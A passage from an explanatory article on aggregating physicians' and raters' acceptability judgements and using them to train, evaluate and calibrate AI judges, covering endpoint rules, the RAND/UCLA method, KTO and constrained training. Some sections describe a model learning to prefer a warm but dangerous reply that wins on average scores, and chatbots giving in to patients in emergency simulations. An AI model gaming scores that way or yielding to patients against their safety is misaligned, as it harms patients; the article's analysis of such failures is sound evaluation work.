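Miller illustrates this with defamation cases, in which a court may have to decide whether a false statement about someone's politics harmed their reputation. If some jurors think the statement places the person too far left and others think it places them too far right, a simple count could make it defamatory to call someone a moderate but not to call them a liberal or a conservative. Miller suggests AI developers face a similar problem when they combine people's judgements of whether a language model's answers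 lean too far left or right.

The two ends of the range don't have to be equally strict. Miller points out that driving too fast and driving too slowly are dangerous in different ways, so a rule for reasonable speeds might treat them differently. In the chest-pain example, false reassurance is probably worse than an unnecessary ambulance. With nine experts, researchers could set p to 7 and q to 3, so that a reply is allowed only if at least seven experts would accept one as relaxed as that.

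However, p + q can't be more than n + 1. If the researchers set both numbers to 3 for experts A, B and C, the lower limit would be 5 and the upper limit 3, so there would be no range. The restriction guarantees that every panel produces a range. It also means that researchers can't require seven supporters at each end from a panel of nine, since 7 + 7 is more than 10. For a medical chatbot, though, this guarantee can be a drawback, because if physicians disagree so much that no reply has strong support, the right response may be to pass the patient to a human.

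### Why use an endpoint rule?

Miller proves that endpoint rules are the only rules that satisfy four conditions.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | Swapping two experts' ranges doesn't change the result |
| Responsiveness | If some experts' ranges widen and none lose any replies, the panel's range doesn't lose any either |
| Continuity | Small changes in the experts' limits cause only small changes in the panel's limits |
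| Ordinal neutrality | Only the order of the outputs matters, not the distances between them |

Adding the condition that a rule should treat both directions alike forces p and q to be equal.

Ordinal neutrality rules out averaging the experts' limits. This suits the chest-pain replies, because nobody can say whether "this week" is as far from "today" as it is from "in the next few weeks". The three lower limits average 2.67, so averaging would include reply 3 in the range. If the researchers had written two extra replies between replies 3 and 4, expert C's lower limit would be the seventh reply on the list and the average would rise to 3.33. Reply 3 would then be excluded, although no expert had changed their mind. The median lower limit would still be reply 2.

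The proof assumes a continuous scale. Miller shows that if positions must be whole numbers, a rule that averages the limits and rounds the results outwards also meets the conditions. For experts A, B and C, this rule gives 2 to 6, the same as the median rule. The case for endpoint rules therefore depends on treating the nine replies as points on a continuous scale of urgency. This seems reasonable, since someone could always write another reply between two existing ones.

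The other conditions are also open to question. Anonymity gives every expert equal weight, but Miller notes that a panel might include both a graduate student and a Nobel laureate. Responsiveness is harder to defend when experts give ranges because they are uncertain. An expert who accepts almost everything may have nothing useful to say, or may be correctly reporting that little is known.

Endpoint rules also give experts no reason to exaggerate. Suppose expert A wants the panel's upper limit to be 7. If the researchers average the upper limits, A can raise the average from 5.33 to 6 by claiming to accept everything up to reply 9. Under the median rule, the upper limit is 6 whether A says 7 or 9. Expert B, who wants an upper limit of 3, can't lower the median by saying 2 and would raise it by saying anything above 6.

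Miller proves that endpoint rules are the only anonymous rules that are immune to such misreporting and also move the panel's range by the same amount when every expert's range moves by that amount. The proof assumes that each expert has one favourite range for the panel, is never worse off when one of the panel's limits moves towards it, and states their own limits directly. In the chest-pain survey, researchers have to estimate the limits from flags, and one physician's answers can affect the estimates for others, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

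### Allowing a reply that hardly anyone accepts

The obvious objection to the median rule is that it allows reply 4, which only expert A accepts. Larger panels don't remove the problem. Under an endpoint rule, at most n − p experts can reject an allowed reply as too relaxed, and at most n − q can reject it as too urgent. The number who accept it is therefore at least:

n − (n − p) − (n − q) = p + q − n

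For nine experts and the median rule, this is 5 + 5 − 9 = 1. The panel would allow a reply even if four experts rejected it as too urgent and four others rejected it as too relaxed. If the panel had only experts B and C, p and q would both be 1, and the rule would allow reply 4 although neither expert accepts it.

Miller answers that the experts are deciding separately whether reply 4 is too relaxed and whether it is too urgent. Most accept something at least as relaxed, and most accept something at least as urgent, so those who object on either ground are outvoted. In law, the alternative could make every possible statement defamatory, and society couldn't function under such a standard. Miller adds that legal standards of this kind have no objectively correct answer.

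This defence is weaker for medical advice, because the patient receives reply 4 itself and the experts may disagree partly about a fact, how likely it is that the pain comes from the heart. If C is right about the risk, the patient could have a heart attack while waiting weeks for an appointment, and B's opposite objection doesn't make the wait any safer. It seems best to report the share of experts who accept each reply alongside the panel's range, and to treat a reply that is inside the range but has little support as unsettled.

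### When the outputs have no natural order

Endpoint rules only work if the outputs can be placed along a line. Nine ways of breaking bad news, for example, might have no natural order.

In earlier work on unordered options, Miller found conditions under which a group can forbid something only if every member rejects it. Large groups are usually diverse, so they would forbid almost nothing. For example, suppose there are three replies and each of three experts accepts a different one. A rule that treats all experts and all replies alike must allow all three replies or none. If it has to allow something, it allows all three, even though two of the three experts reject each one.

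Researchers can avoid this by allowing the panel to reject every output, as a simple majority count does. If the outputs have no order, the accepted set also cannot have a gap in the middle, so counting the experts who accept each output is a sensible default.

Many sets of outputs are only partly ordered. The chest-pain replies differ in urgency, but one of them could also recommend the wrong dose of a medicine. Researchers could first remove any reply that, say, a third of its raters flag for a fault unrelated to urgency, then apply an endpoint rule to the rest. This requires knowing why physicians flagged each reply, which is another reason to ask them at the end of the survey.

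If outputs vary along two ordered dimensions, such as urgency and level of detail, each expert's acceptable set is a region instead of a range. A region has no simple pair of limits to combine, and Miller leaves this case to future research.

### Finding the limits when each expert sees three replies

So far, every expert has judged all nine replies. In the incomplete design, each physician judges only three, so the researchers usually know that physician's limits only roughly. For example, a physician who accepts replies 2 and 5 but rejects 9 has an upper limit from 5 to 8 and a lower limit of 1 or 2.

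The table gives three invented physicians' flags and the narrowest and widest ranges that fit them.

| Replies seen | Rejected | Narrowest range | Widest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 9 | 9 | 2 to 5 | 1 to 8 |
| 3, 4, 7 | 3 | 4 to 7 | 4 to 9 |
| 1, 6, 8 | 1, 8 | 6 only | 2 to 7 |

Endpoint rules are responsive, so researchers can bound the panel's range by applying the same rule to the narrowest ranges and then to the widest. The median rule gives 4 to 6 for the narrowest ranges and 2 to 8 for the widest. The panel therefore allows replies 4 to 6 and doesn't allow 1 or 9, but the flags don't determine whether it allows 2, 3, 7 or 8.

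Recruiting more physicians would make these bounds more reliable but not necessarily much narrower, because each physician would still leave gaps of the same size. To narrow them, researchers need a model of how limits vary among physicians. Let F(x) be the share of physicians whose lower limit is at or below reply x, and G(x) the share whose upper limit is at or above it. If every physician accepts at least one reply and has a range without gaps, then:

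share who accept reply x = F(x) + G(x) − 1

Suppose 20% of physicians accept reply 4. F and G must then add up to 120%. If they are 60% each, the median rule allows the reply, but if they are 100% and 20%, it doesn't. To apply an endpoint rule, researchers therefore need to know in which direction the other physicians object, as well as how many accept the reply.

The physicians' other answers provide part of this information. Someone who accepts reply 2 and rejects reply 5 presumably finds reply 5 too urgent. Researchers can also ask physicians at the end of the survey whether each reply they flagged was too urgent, not urgent enough or wrong in some other way. Suppose nine physicians rate reply 4, and two accept it, four call it too urgent and three call it not urgent enough. Six of the nine then have a lower limit at or below reply 4, and five have an upper limit at or above it. Both are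 majorities, so the median rule allows reply 4.

A model is still useful because different physicians rate each reply. By chance, reply 7's raters may be more tolerant of urgent advice than reply 6's, which would make G rise from reply 6 to reply 7. G can't rise within a single group of physicians, because anyone whose upper limit is at least 7 also has an upper limit of at least 6. A model can keep F from falling and G from rising as urgency increases, and can also estimate the uncertainty in the panel's limits.

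If a physician accepts replies 2 and 9 but rejects reply 5, their answers don't fit a single unbroken range. They may have flagged the wrong reply or found a fault in reply 5 unrelated to urgency. They may also think the pain is either trivial or an emergency, so that an intermediate wait makes no sense. Each physician sees one reply from each of the three strata, so there are eight possible patterns of flags, and only this one is inconsistent with a single range. If this pattern is common and the physicians' reasons are about urgency, the researchers should abandon the range and report acceptance for each reply separately.

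### How medical panels combine ratings

Medicine has an established procedure for combining experts' judgements of what is acceptable. Researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed it in the 1980s to find out how often doctors performed operations and tests that patients didn't need. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes how it works.

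The organisers review the medical evidence and write scenarios, often hundreds, each describing a type of patient who might have the procedure. Experts, typically nine, rate the procedure for each scenario from 1 to 9. A 1 means the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. A 5 can mean that harms and benefits are about equal or that the expert can't decide, so it has the same ambiguity as a blank flag in the chest-pain survey.

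The experts first rate the scenarios at home. They then meet for a day or two, see how their ratings compare with the others', discuss the differences and rate everything again individually. The moderator doesn't push for consensus. The aim is to find out which disagreements are real and which come from fatigue or misunderstanding.

The organisers classify each scenario by its median rating:

| Median rating | Classification |
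|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | Appropriate |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain |
| 1 to 3 | Inappropriate |

If the experts disagree, the scenario is classed as uncertain, whatever its median rating. For a panel of nine, disagreement usually means at least three ratings of 1 to 3 and at least three of 7 to 9. Suppose nine physicians rated a chest-pain reply 2, 3, 3, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The median of 7 would make the reply appropriate, but it is classed as uncertain because three ratings fall between 1 and 3 and five fall between 7 and 9.

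The disagreement rule can miss a divided panel if its members avoid one end of the scale. In an example from the manual, six of twelve experts give ratings of 1 to 3 and the other six give ratings of 6 to 8. Only two of the higher ratings are 7 or above, and a panel of twelve needs four at each end, so the rule finds no disagreement. Researchers in Madrid developed an alternative based on the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings. The panel disagrees if:

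distance > 2.35 + 1.5 × (how far the midpoint of the two percentiles is from 5)

In the example, the percentiles are 2.3 and 6.0, so the distance between them is 3.7. Their midpoint is 4.15, which is 0.85 from 5, so the threshold is about 3.63. The distance exceeds the threshold, so the panel disagrees.

The "uncertain" category would be useful in the chest-pain survey because it can record that the experts are divided on reply 4, which a two-way rule has to either allow or reject. However, the method classifies each scenario separately, so it can produce odd results like the gap at reply 4. Fitch and colleagues give the example of a panel that finds heart surgery appropriate for a patient with a negative stress test but inappropriate for the same patient with a positive one. They cite two studies that found few such inconsistencies.

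### Would another panel draw the same line?

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested whether different panels reach the same conclusions. They randomly selected three panels of nine from a list of nominated experts and had each panel rate the same scenarios for coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart. Three other panels rated scenarios for hysterectomy.

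| Judgement | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa for all three panels |
|---|---|---|
| Is revascularisation inappropriate? | 94% to 96% | 0.52 |
| Is revascularisation necessary? | 92% to 93% | 0.83 |
| Is hysterectomy inappropriate? | 70% to 88% | 0.51 |

Agreement on inappropriate revascularisation was 94–96%, but the kappa of 0.52 was only moderate, probably because panels rarely called revascularisation inappropriate. When Shekelle and colleagues applied the panels' criteria to real patients, the share of procedures classified as inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, while the share classified as necessary varied by only 20%. They concluded that the criteria could help compare populations but shouldn't by themselves determine an individual patient's care.

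The panels in that study all mixed specialties. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compared panels with different memberships, which each rated 2,894 scenarios. A panel of only ophthalmologists, who perform the surgery, classified 0.4% of the scenarios as overuse, while two panels from several specialties classified 6.6% and 7.3%. Fitch and colleagues report the same pattern elsewhere: on mixed panels, doctors who perform a procedure rate it most favourably and primary care doctors rate it least favourably.

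These results suggest that a second group of physicians could easily reach a different verdict on a borderline reply in the chest-pain survey, especially if the group had a different mix of specialties. Each reply has nine ratings, the same number as in a RAND/UCLA panel, but the survey's raters don't meet to correct misunderstandings. Researchers could check this by dividing the 27 physicians into their three rounds of nine and comparing the results, although each round has only three ratings per reply.

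Panels can disagree about borderline cases and still be right about clear ones. In 1984, a panel rated carotid endarterectomy, an operation on an artery in the neck, when only one randomised trial of it existed. Fitch and colleagues report that six more trials over the next 14 years confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 scenarios and contradicted none. Those scenarios covered about 30% of operations on real patients, so the ratings that applied to most operations remained untested.

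### Majorities of three

Two studies from 2026 combined acceptability or approval ratings of AI answers. The raters in both were members of the public instead of experts.

In the Malaysian study mentioned earlier, Chua and colleagues asked participants directly which answers were acceptable. They drew topics from Malaysian online forums, social media and podcasts, and wrote prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Three language models answered each prompt. Twenty participants from several ethnic groups marked each answer as acceptable or not and briefly explained why. They were told that they could accept any number of answers and that there was no single correct one.

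Three randomly assigned participants judged each of 107 prompts, giving 963 ratings, of which 625 (65%) were "acceptable". On 85 prompts (the 79% given earlier), more than one answer had the support of at least two participants. All three participants accepted more than one answer on only 23 prompts (21.5%).

Chua and colleagues argue that choosing one winner per prompt hides support for the other answers. The answers labelled A, B and C won 57, 36 and 14 prompts, but a majority of participants accepted them on 79, 80 and 73. For example, all three participants accepted practical advice about expressing solidarity with Gaza at work, and two of them also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations. The difference in wins partly reflects how the researchers broke ties, because 44 prompts had no single most accepted answer.

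The 79% figure also isn't evidence that participants agreed about which answers were acceptable, because participants who accepted answers at random would have produced nearly the same result. Suppose every participant had a 65% chance of accepting any answer, whatever it said. At least two of the three participants would then accept an answer about 72% of the time, which matches the actual figure. If the three answers to a prompt were independent, about 80% of prompts would have more than one answer with majority support, compared with the actual 79%.

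There is better evidence that individuals accept several answers. Participants accepted more than one of the three answers in 225 of the 321 cases (70%) where they judged a prompt, and rejected all three in only six. Their written explanations also suggest that they had reasons for their choices. But three raters can't establish which answers have majority support in a wider population. When two out of three accept an answer, the 95% Wilson interval for its support runs from 21% to 94%. An answer that 40% of people would accept has a 35% chance of winning a majority of three raters.

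Chua and colleagues suggest that the true figure is probably above 79%, because random assignment gave some regional or ethnic questions to people outside the relevant group. This is possible, but the sample can't confirm it, because the researchers could use data from only 20 of the 44 people they selected, and some of the older age bands contained a single person.

### Approval from opposing sides

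A majority rule can also hide a divided population. If 70% of people are on one side of an issue, an answer can win a large majority while nearly everyone on the smaller side rejects it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring each side's approval separately and giving both sides equal weight, whatever their size.

Their method first discards any answer if another answer has more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The method then selects the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. Without the first step, it could select an answer that both sides dislike equally, because that answer also has no gap.

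The study covered 20 divisive US issues, such as abortion and gun control. For each issue, the researchers adapted ten prompts, nearly all from Reddit posts. Each prompt received eight answers, making 1,600 in total: the ordinary answers of five language models, two answers arguing for opposite sides, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side. The 7,434 participants each gave their own position on four randomly chosen issues and rated one random answer on each, so the study used a large incomplete design. They answered seven questions about each answer, giving 208,152 ratings.

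The researchers converted agreement with "I approve of this AI response" to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The table shows averages over the 20 issues for six of the eight kinds of answer.

| Answer | Approval from conservative side | Approval from liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
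| Claude's ordinary answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GPT's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer won under the two-step method on 60% of issues. Grok's ordinary answer was nearly as even, but it never won, because another kind of answer almost always did better with both sides. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The average loss when people read a balanced answer instead of one that argued their own side was less than 10%, though it reached 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Some participants objected to including the other side at all.

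Like Jackson's averages, a score of 0.60 can hide disagreement, and it doesn't mean that 60% of people found the answer acceptable. The share of very low ratings is closer to a flag. Across all seven questions, an average of 4% of ratings of balanced answers were 0.25 or below, compared with 7% for the models' ordinary answers and 14% for one-sided answers. The results also describe kinds of answer better than individual answers, because each of the 1,600 answers had about 19 raters, divided between two sides, while each kind had about 186 per issue.

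Researchers must also decide which groups count as sides. Stray and colleagues used an established survey question to choose two for each issue. They suggest that future studies could find the groups from the data. With k sides, any group that has similar views and makes up at least 1/k of the population would then be represented. They deliberately chose disputes about values, and acknowledge that approval isn't the same as truth.

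In the chest-pain survey, the natural groups are the specialties. If every cardiologist and emergency physician accepts a reply and every general practitioner rejects it, two-thirds of the panel accept it, but a rule requiring a majority within each specialty would block it. Blocking it would be sensible if the general practitioners had noticed a real danger, but not if they were mistaken about the medical evidence, since approval from every group has no special value on a question of fact. The rule would also require many more physicians, because each reply has only three ratings from each specialty, so two flags from one specialty would be enough to block it.

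## How are the judgements used to train and evaluate AI systems?

Developers can use a panel's scores and flags to train a model, choose among its answers, measure how often those answers are acceptable, or calibrate an automated judge.

### Letting a reward model reject everything

To give best-of-N sampling a pass mark, Rho and Lee treat a rater's rejection of every answer as an outside option and fix its reward at zero. If a rater sees J answers with rewards R₁ to R_J, then:

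P(choose answer i) = exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_J))

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_J))

The 1 in the denominator is exp(0), for the outside option. If two answers have rewards of 1 and −1, raters choose the first 67% of the time, choose the second 9% of the time and reject both 24% of the time. Adding a constant to both rewards would change the rejection rate, so the choices determine the level of the rewards as well as the differences between them. Rho and Lee treat an answer as acceptable if its reward is above zero, meaning that raters shown only that answer would choose it more than half the time.

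The raw rejection rate is a poor measure of acceptability because it depends on how many answers raters see. If two answers each have a reward of −0.5, the formula predicts that raters will still choose one of them 55% of the time. With nine such answers, they would choose one 85% of the time.

The chest-pain survey avoids this problem because physicians flag each reply separately. With a single answer, the formula reduces to the flag equation from the section on severity, with R = a × (Q − c). The panel's flags can therefore train this kind of reward model without comparisons, while the scores help estimate each reply's quality, Q.

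Rho and Lee use the rewards to decide when to stop generating. The system writes answers in batches and stops when the best one so far passes a threshold. If none passes, it can return nothing or hand the question to a person. A threshold of zero is too low for this purpose, because the winner of a large batch is often an answer that the reward model has overrated. They therefore collect rewards on hard prompts, where fewer than about 5% of answers seem acceptable, and choose the threshold τ for N answers so that:

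F(τ)^N = F(0)

F(r) is the share of those rewards at or below r. Suppose 90% are at or below zero, so a single answer has a 10% chance of passing. For the chance that at least one of 16 answers passes to stay at 10%, the threshold must be higher than 99.3% of the rewards.

The experiment used a small language model to continue film reviews, with up to 32 attempts per prompt. The table compares ordinary best-of-32 sampling with two batches of 16.

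| | Best of 32 | Batches, strict threshold | Batches, threshold of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable outputs accepted | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Acceptable outputs rejected | 74 | 548 | 73 |
| Share of accepted outputs that were acceptable (precision) | 88.0% | 94.3% | 87.0% |
| Share of acceptable outputs that were accepted (recall) | 95.4% | 65.7% | 95.4% |

The strict threshold cut false acceptances by 70%, but it rejected about three additional acceptable outputs for every unacceptable one it stopped. That could be worthwhile for a medical chatbot if a nurse can answer instead, but not if the patient gets no answer. The threshold of zero reduced the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds but did not improve reliability.

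Rho and Lee used a sentiment classifier instead of human raters, and "acceptable" meant that a review sounded positive. They also generated the simulated choices from the same formula that their reward model assumes. Physicians who reject a reply because of one dangerous sentence would probably be harder to predict.

### Learning from good and bad labels

Developers can also train a language model directly on separate labels for good and bad outputs. The best-known method is Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its name refers to two psychologists who found that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. For each reply, let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely the model in training is to write it than the original model was. The reference point z is roughly the average of r over the model's own outputs. KTO then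 gives each label a value:

value of a good reply = w(good) × σ(β(r − z))

value of a bad reply = w(bad) × σ(β(z − r))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), β controls how quickly the value levels off, and the developer chooses the two weights. Training increases the total value by making good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. Later in 2024, Jung and colleagues framed the same task as training a classifier to separate good replies from bad ones.

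The weights matter when physicians disagree. If six physicians allow a reply and three flag it, training pushes the reply's probability up in proportion to 6 × w(good) and down in proportion to 3 × w(bad). With equal weights, the reply becomes more likely. If bad labels count double, the two pushes cancel, so a two-to-one weight favours any reply that fewer than a third of physicians flag. A developer who chooses weights only to get good test results may set this cut-off without realising it.

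Each label also has to reflect a rater's actual judgement of whether the reply is acceptable. Rho and Lee point out that this line of work often treats the preferred answer in a comparison as "desirable". Reply 3 would then get a good label if a physician preferred it to reply 2, whether or not the physician found it acceptable.

Flags can improve training on comparisons too. Direct preference optimisation on physician A's scores would train a model to favour reply 5 over reply 9, and both over reply 2, although A flagged only reply 2 as unacceptable. A developer who wants to preserve the whole acceptable set could train only on the two comparisons that pair an acceptable reply with reply 2.

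Developers often build comparisons by having a model write N answers and pairing the best with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger N makes the comparisons clearer but leaves middling answers underrepresented. They also find that the learned reward gap between two answers grows with the share of the model's answers that fall between them in quality. A barely acceptable reply and a barely unacceptable one could therefore get nearly equal rewards just because the model seldom writes anything between them. The survey's strata help add borderline replies to the data, which should make the difference between the two easier to learn.

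### Keeping the flag separate from the score

Suppose a new reply to a patient with chest pain is warm, clear and thorough, but tells the patient to take a friend's heart medicine before the next run. Six physicians miss the danger and score the reply 95. Three notice it, flag the reply and score it 30, so the average is 73. A plain but safe reply gets 60 from all nine. A model trained to maximise the average score would learn to prefer the dangerous reply.

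Subtracting a penalty for flags doesn't reliably fix this. If the penalty is 50 points multiplied by the share of physicians who flag a reply, the dangerous reply falls to 57. But if friendlier wording adds 5 points to every score that reply receives, it rises to 62 and is ahead again.

The developer could instead set a constraint, allowing only replies that at most 20% of physicians would flag, and choose the highest-scoring of those. This rules out the dangerous reply however well it is written, unless a rewrite removes the fault or hides it from the physicians who noticed it.

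To use a constraint in training, the developer needs one model that predicts the score and another that predicts the chance of a flag. Training then maximises the AI system's average score while keeping its average chance of a flag below a limit. The algorithm can do this by subtracting a penalty for predicted flags from the score and increasing the penalty until the system meets the limit. The limit should apply to each type of prompt, because a system could meet an overall limit of 5% while writing unacceptable replies half the time on one prompt in ten.

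Point-based marking schemes can have the same weakness as average scores. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reviews an OpenAI benchmark built from clinicians' conversations with chatbots. The benchmark's criteria carry between −10 and +10 points, with deductions for unsafe behaviour. An answer that loses 10 points for unsafe advice can recover them by satisfying two 5-point criteria.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, avoid such trade-offs with an ordered rule. Four language models answered 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, using only passages that the researchers supplied. When the passages contained the answer, the researchers compared each pair of responses on these criteria, in this order:

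1. Did the response attempt an answer?
2. Did the passages support it?
3. Was it legally correct?
4. Was it complete?

The first difference between two responses decided the comparison, so an incomplete answer supported by the passages beat a complete but unsupported one. When the passages didn't contain the answer, a response that declined to answer beat any that tried. The rule produced 1,220 preferences from 3,600 comparisons, and the rest were ties.

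Training on this kind of data, along with general examples, improved a model's accuracy at picking the preferred response by up to 25.6 percentage points. But the labels came from an AI judge, not lawyers. When three other AI judges relabelled the data, 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same and 1.2% reversed. This doesn't show whether lawyers would have agreed with the AI judges.

### Reporting the share of acceptable outputs

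Average scores cause a similar problem in evaluation. Suppose one chatbot writes 95 acceptable replies that score 75 and five flagged replies that score 10, while another writes 100 acceptable replies that score 68. The first has the higher average, 72 to 68, but gives one patient in 20 an unacceptable answer. A developer should report the share of acceptable outputs first and use the average score to compare systems that do equally well on that share. Estimating the share requires a random sample of the model's outputs, or a stratified sample with the weights described earlier.

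An acceptable range can also help evaluate new replies. If the panel accepts the levels of urgency from reply 3 to reply 6, a nurse could check whether a new reply falls within that range. Someone must still check for other faults, such as a wrong dose.

For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists judged whether each of more than 1,800 responses was desirable or undesirable. The table compares an updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o.

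| Type of conversation | Responses reviewed | Reduction in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% |

These relative reductions don't show how often either model failed. For example, a fall from 60% to 37% and one from 5% to 3% are both reductions of about 39%. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, so even the underlying failure rates would not describe ordinary use.

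The clinicians agreed on 71–77% of verdicts. If half the responses were undesirable, kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. If only a fifth were, two clinicians would agree 68% of the time by chance, and kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28. Reporting the share of undesirable responses alongside the agreement rate would show which range is closer.

Agreement is also limited in HealthBench, OpenAI's larger benchmark, which uses criteria written by physicians. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether a response met a criterion. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between two physicians and between physicians and an AI grader. Matching the level of agreement between physicians is therefore a modest achievement for an AI grader.

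It helps to report categories separately, because a single share can hide changes in different directions. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 scored better than the August version on threatening harassment (0.706 against 0.653) but slightly worse on extremism (0.925 against 0.933).

### Calibrating automated judges

An AI judge can rate every output a developer wants to test, but its pass mark may differ from the panel's. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers written by clinicians and AI systems. They then had several language models score the same answers using the physicians' marking schemes. The table shows average scores on two of the tasks, as a percentage of the maximum.

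| Judge | Diagnoses for published hospital cases | Diagnostic reasoning on longer cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 59% |

These differences varied by task, so subtracting a fixed amount for each judge would not correct them. Claude was the harshest of the three on the hospital cases but more lenient than the physicians on emergency cases.

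Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, on some of the physicians' scores. Its agreement with the physicians rose from 82% to 92% on the hospital cases, matching the agreement between physicians. On the longer cases, it rose from 46% to 61%, still below the 67% between physicians and Gemini's 68% without this training. Putting five scored examples in the instructions was less dependable and made agreement worse on one task.

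The researchers describe training sets of 2 to 46 cases per task, but each case can have many answers. Two of the longer cases supplied 93 scored responses. The measure of agreement was lenient, since it counted a judge as correct if its score was within one point on a five-point scale, or within 10% on the other tasks. A judge could meet that standard and still misclassify a borderline reply.

Without extra copies of rare scores in the training data, the judge drifted towards the most common scores. On one task its kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51, although the share of scores it got nearly right hardly changed. A judge for the chest-pain survey could similarly learn to allow everything if flags were rare, so the developer should include plenty of flagged replies and check how many of them the judge catches.

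A calibrated judge also reproduces the panel's standard, including its mistakes. Buckley and colleagues suggest using this to compare panels, by training one judge on generalists' scores and another on specialists'. In the chest-pain survey, separate judges for general practitioners and emergency physicians could predict where the two specialties would disagree, though the survey would need many more ratings from each specialty.

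An AI judge that agrees with clinicians on one verdict may disagree with them on another. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), which tests whether chatbots give in to patients in simulated emergency consultations, a panel of three AI judges matched two clinicians almost perfectly on whether the chatbot gave in. But the panel labelled 55.8% of conversations as appropriate refusals, while the clinicians labelled 49.5% and 44.2%. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for every criterion. It cites a study in which the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and pooling the judges helped little. A developer should therefore test a judge's flags and scores separately.

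### From expert interviews to an automated judge

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe a full process for building such judges at the company Forum AI. They give different people the jobs of setting the standards and applying them:

1. Senior practitioners, such as former intelligence directors and hospital leaders, judge AI outputs in interviews and explain their reasoning.
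2. A small internal group turns the interviews into written standards, with a rating scale and space for a rater's reasons.
3. Other experts, mostly people who took no part in setting the standards, apply them independently to a varied set of outputs.
4. Engineers adjust an AI judge until it reproduces the experts' labels, without changing the standards to suit the judge.

If the experts in step 3 disagree, a senior expert decides the label. If experts repeatedly disagree about the same standard, the team takes this as a sign that its wording is unclear and revises it. Sometimes experts understand the standard and still disagree, which Goldfarb and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism". A larger group then considers the case and decides by majority vote if it can't agree.

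They tested the process on AI answers about the news. Two experts labelled the sources the answers cited and judged whether the answers were politically neutral. The table gives results on outputs the engineers had not used to adjust the judge. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, where 1 is a perfect match with the experts' final labels.

| Label | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Match between judge and experts (F1) |
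|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The experts met the target alpha of 0.67 on every label except political lean. The two columns use different scales, so an F1 above the alpha doesn't mean the judge was more reliable than the experts.

Results were weaker for whole answers. When the researchers averaged the quality of all the sources in an answer, the judge's scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.37, and its typical error was 12.8 points out of 100. Two AI agents that wrote their own marking schemes did worse, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.16 and errors of about 28 points.

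Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that capable models can't recover expert standards by themselves. But the agents never saw the experts' categories or labels, so they had to guess what the experts meant by a good source. A fairer test of the interviews would be to give an ordinary model the finished standards and measure how much the remaining steps add. The company was also testing its own product.

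The process suits questions with one best label. When physicians rate acceptability, a majority vote removes information about disagreement that the developer may need. Goldfarb and colleagues plan to preserve ambiguous cases in future. If five of nine physicians accept reply 4, a judge trained on the majority verdict learns that the reply is acceptable. The developer could instead train the judge to predict that 44% of physicians would flag the reply, then decide separately how much opposition is too much.

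### The cost of each prompt

If each of the 27 physicians spends five minutes on the survey, one prompt takes 2.25 physician hours. Covering 5,000 prompts would take 11,250 hours, and the flags would apply only to the replies the physicians had read.

HealthBench instead uses experts' time to develop grading criteria. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians helped to build the benchmark, which contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. An automated grader can apply those criteria to any number of new answers, but it can detect only faults the physicians anticipated. A developer could use the survey on a small sample of important prompts, then use the results to write criteria and calibrate an automated grader for the rest.

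*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) estimates what an online community accepts from its existing posts, so nobody has to label anything. The method treats a new response as more acceptable if it resembles many posts that the community has kept and engaged with in similar discussions. Gerard and Volkova warn that acceptance is not endorsement, because it also reflects moderators' power and who chooses to take part. The method would also disadvantage an excellent answer of a kind the community had never seen. It seems a poor basis for medical limits, since a forum can accept dangerous advice for years.

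### Limits that go out of date
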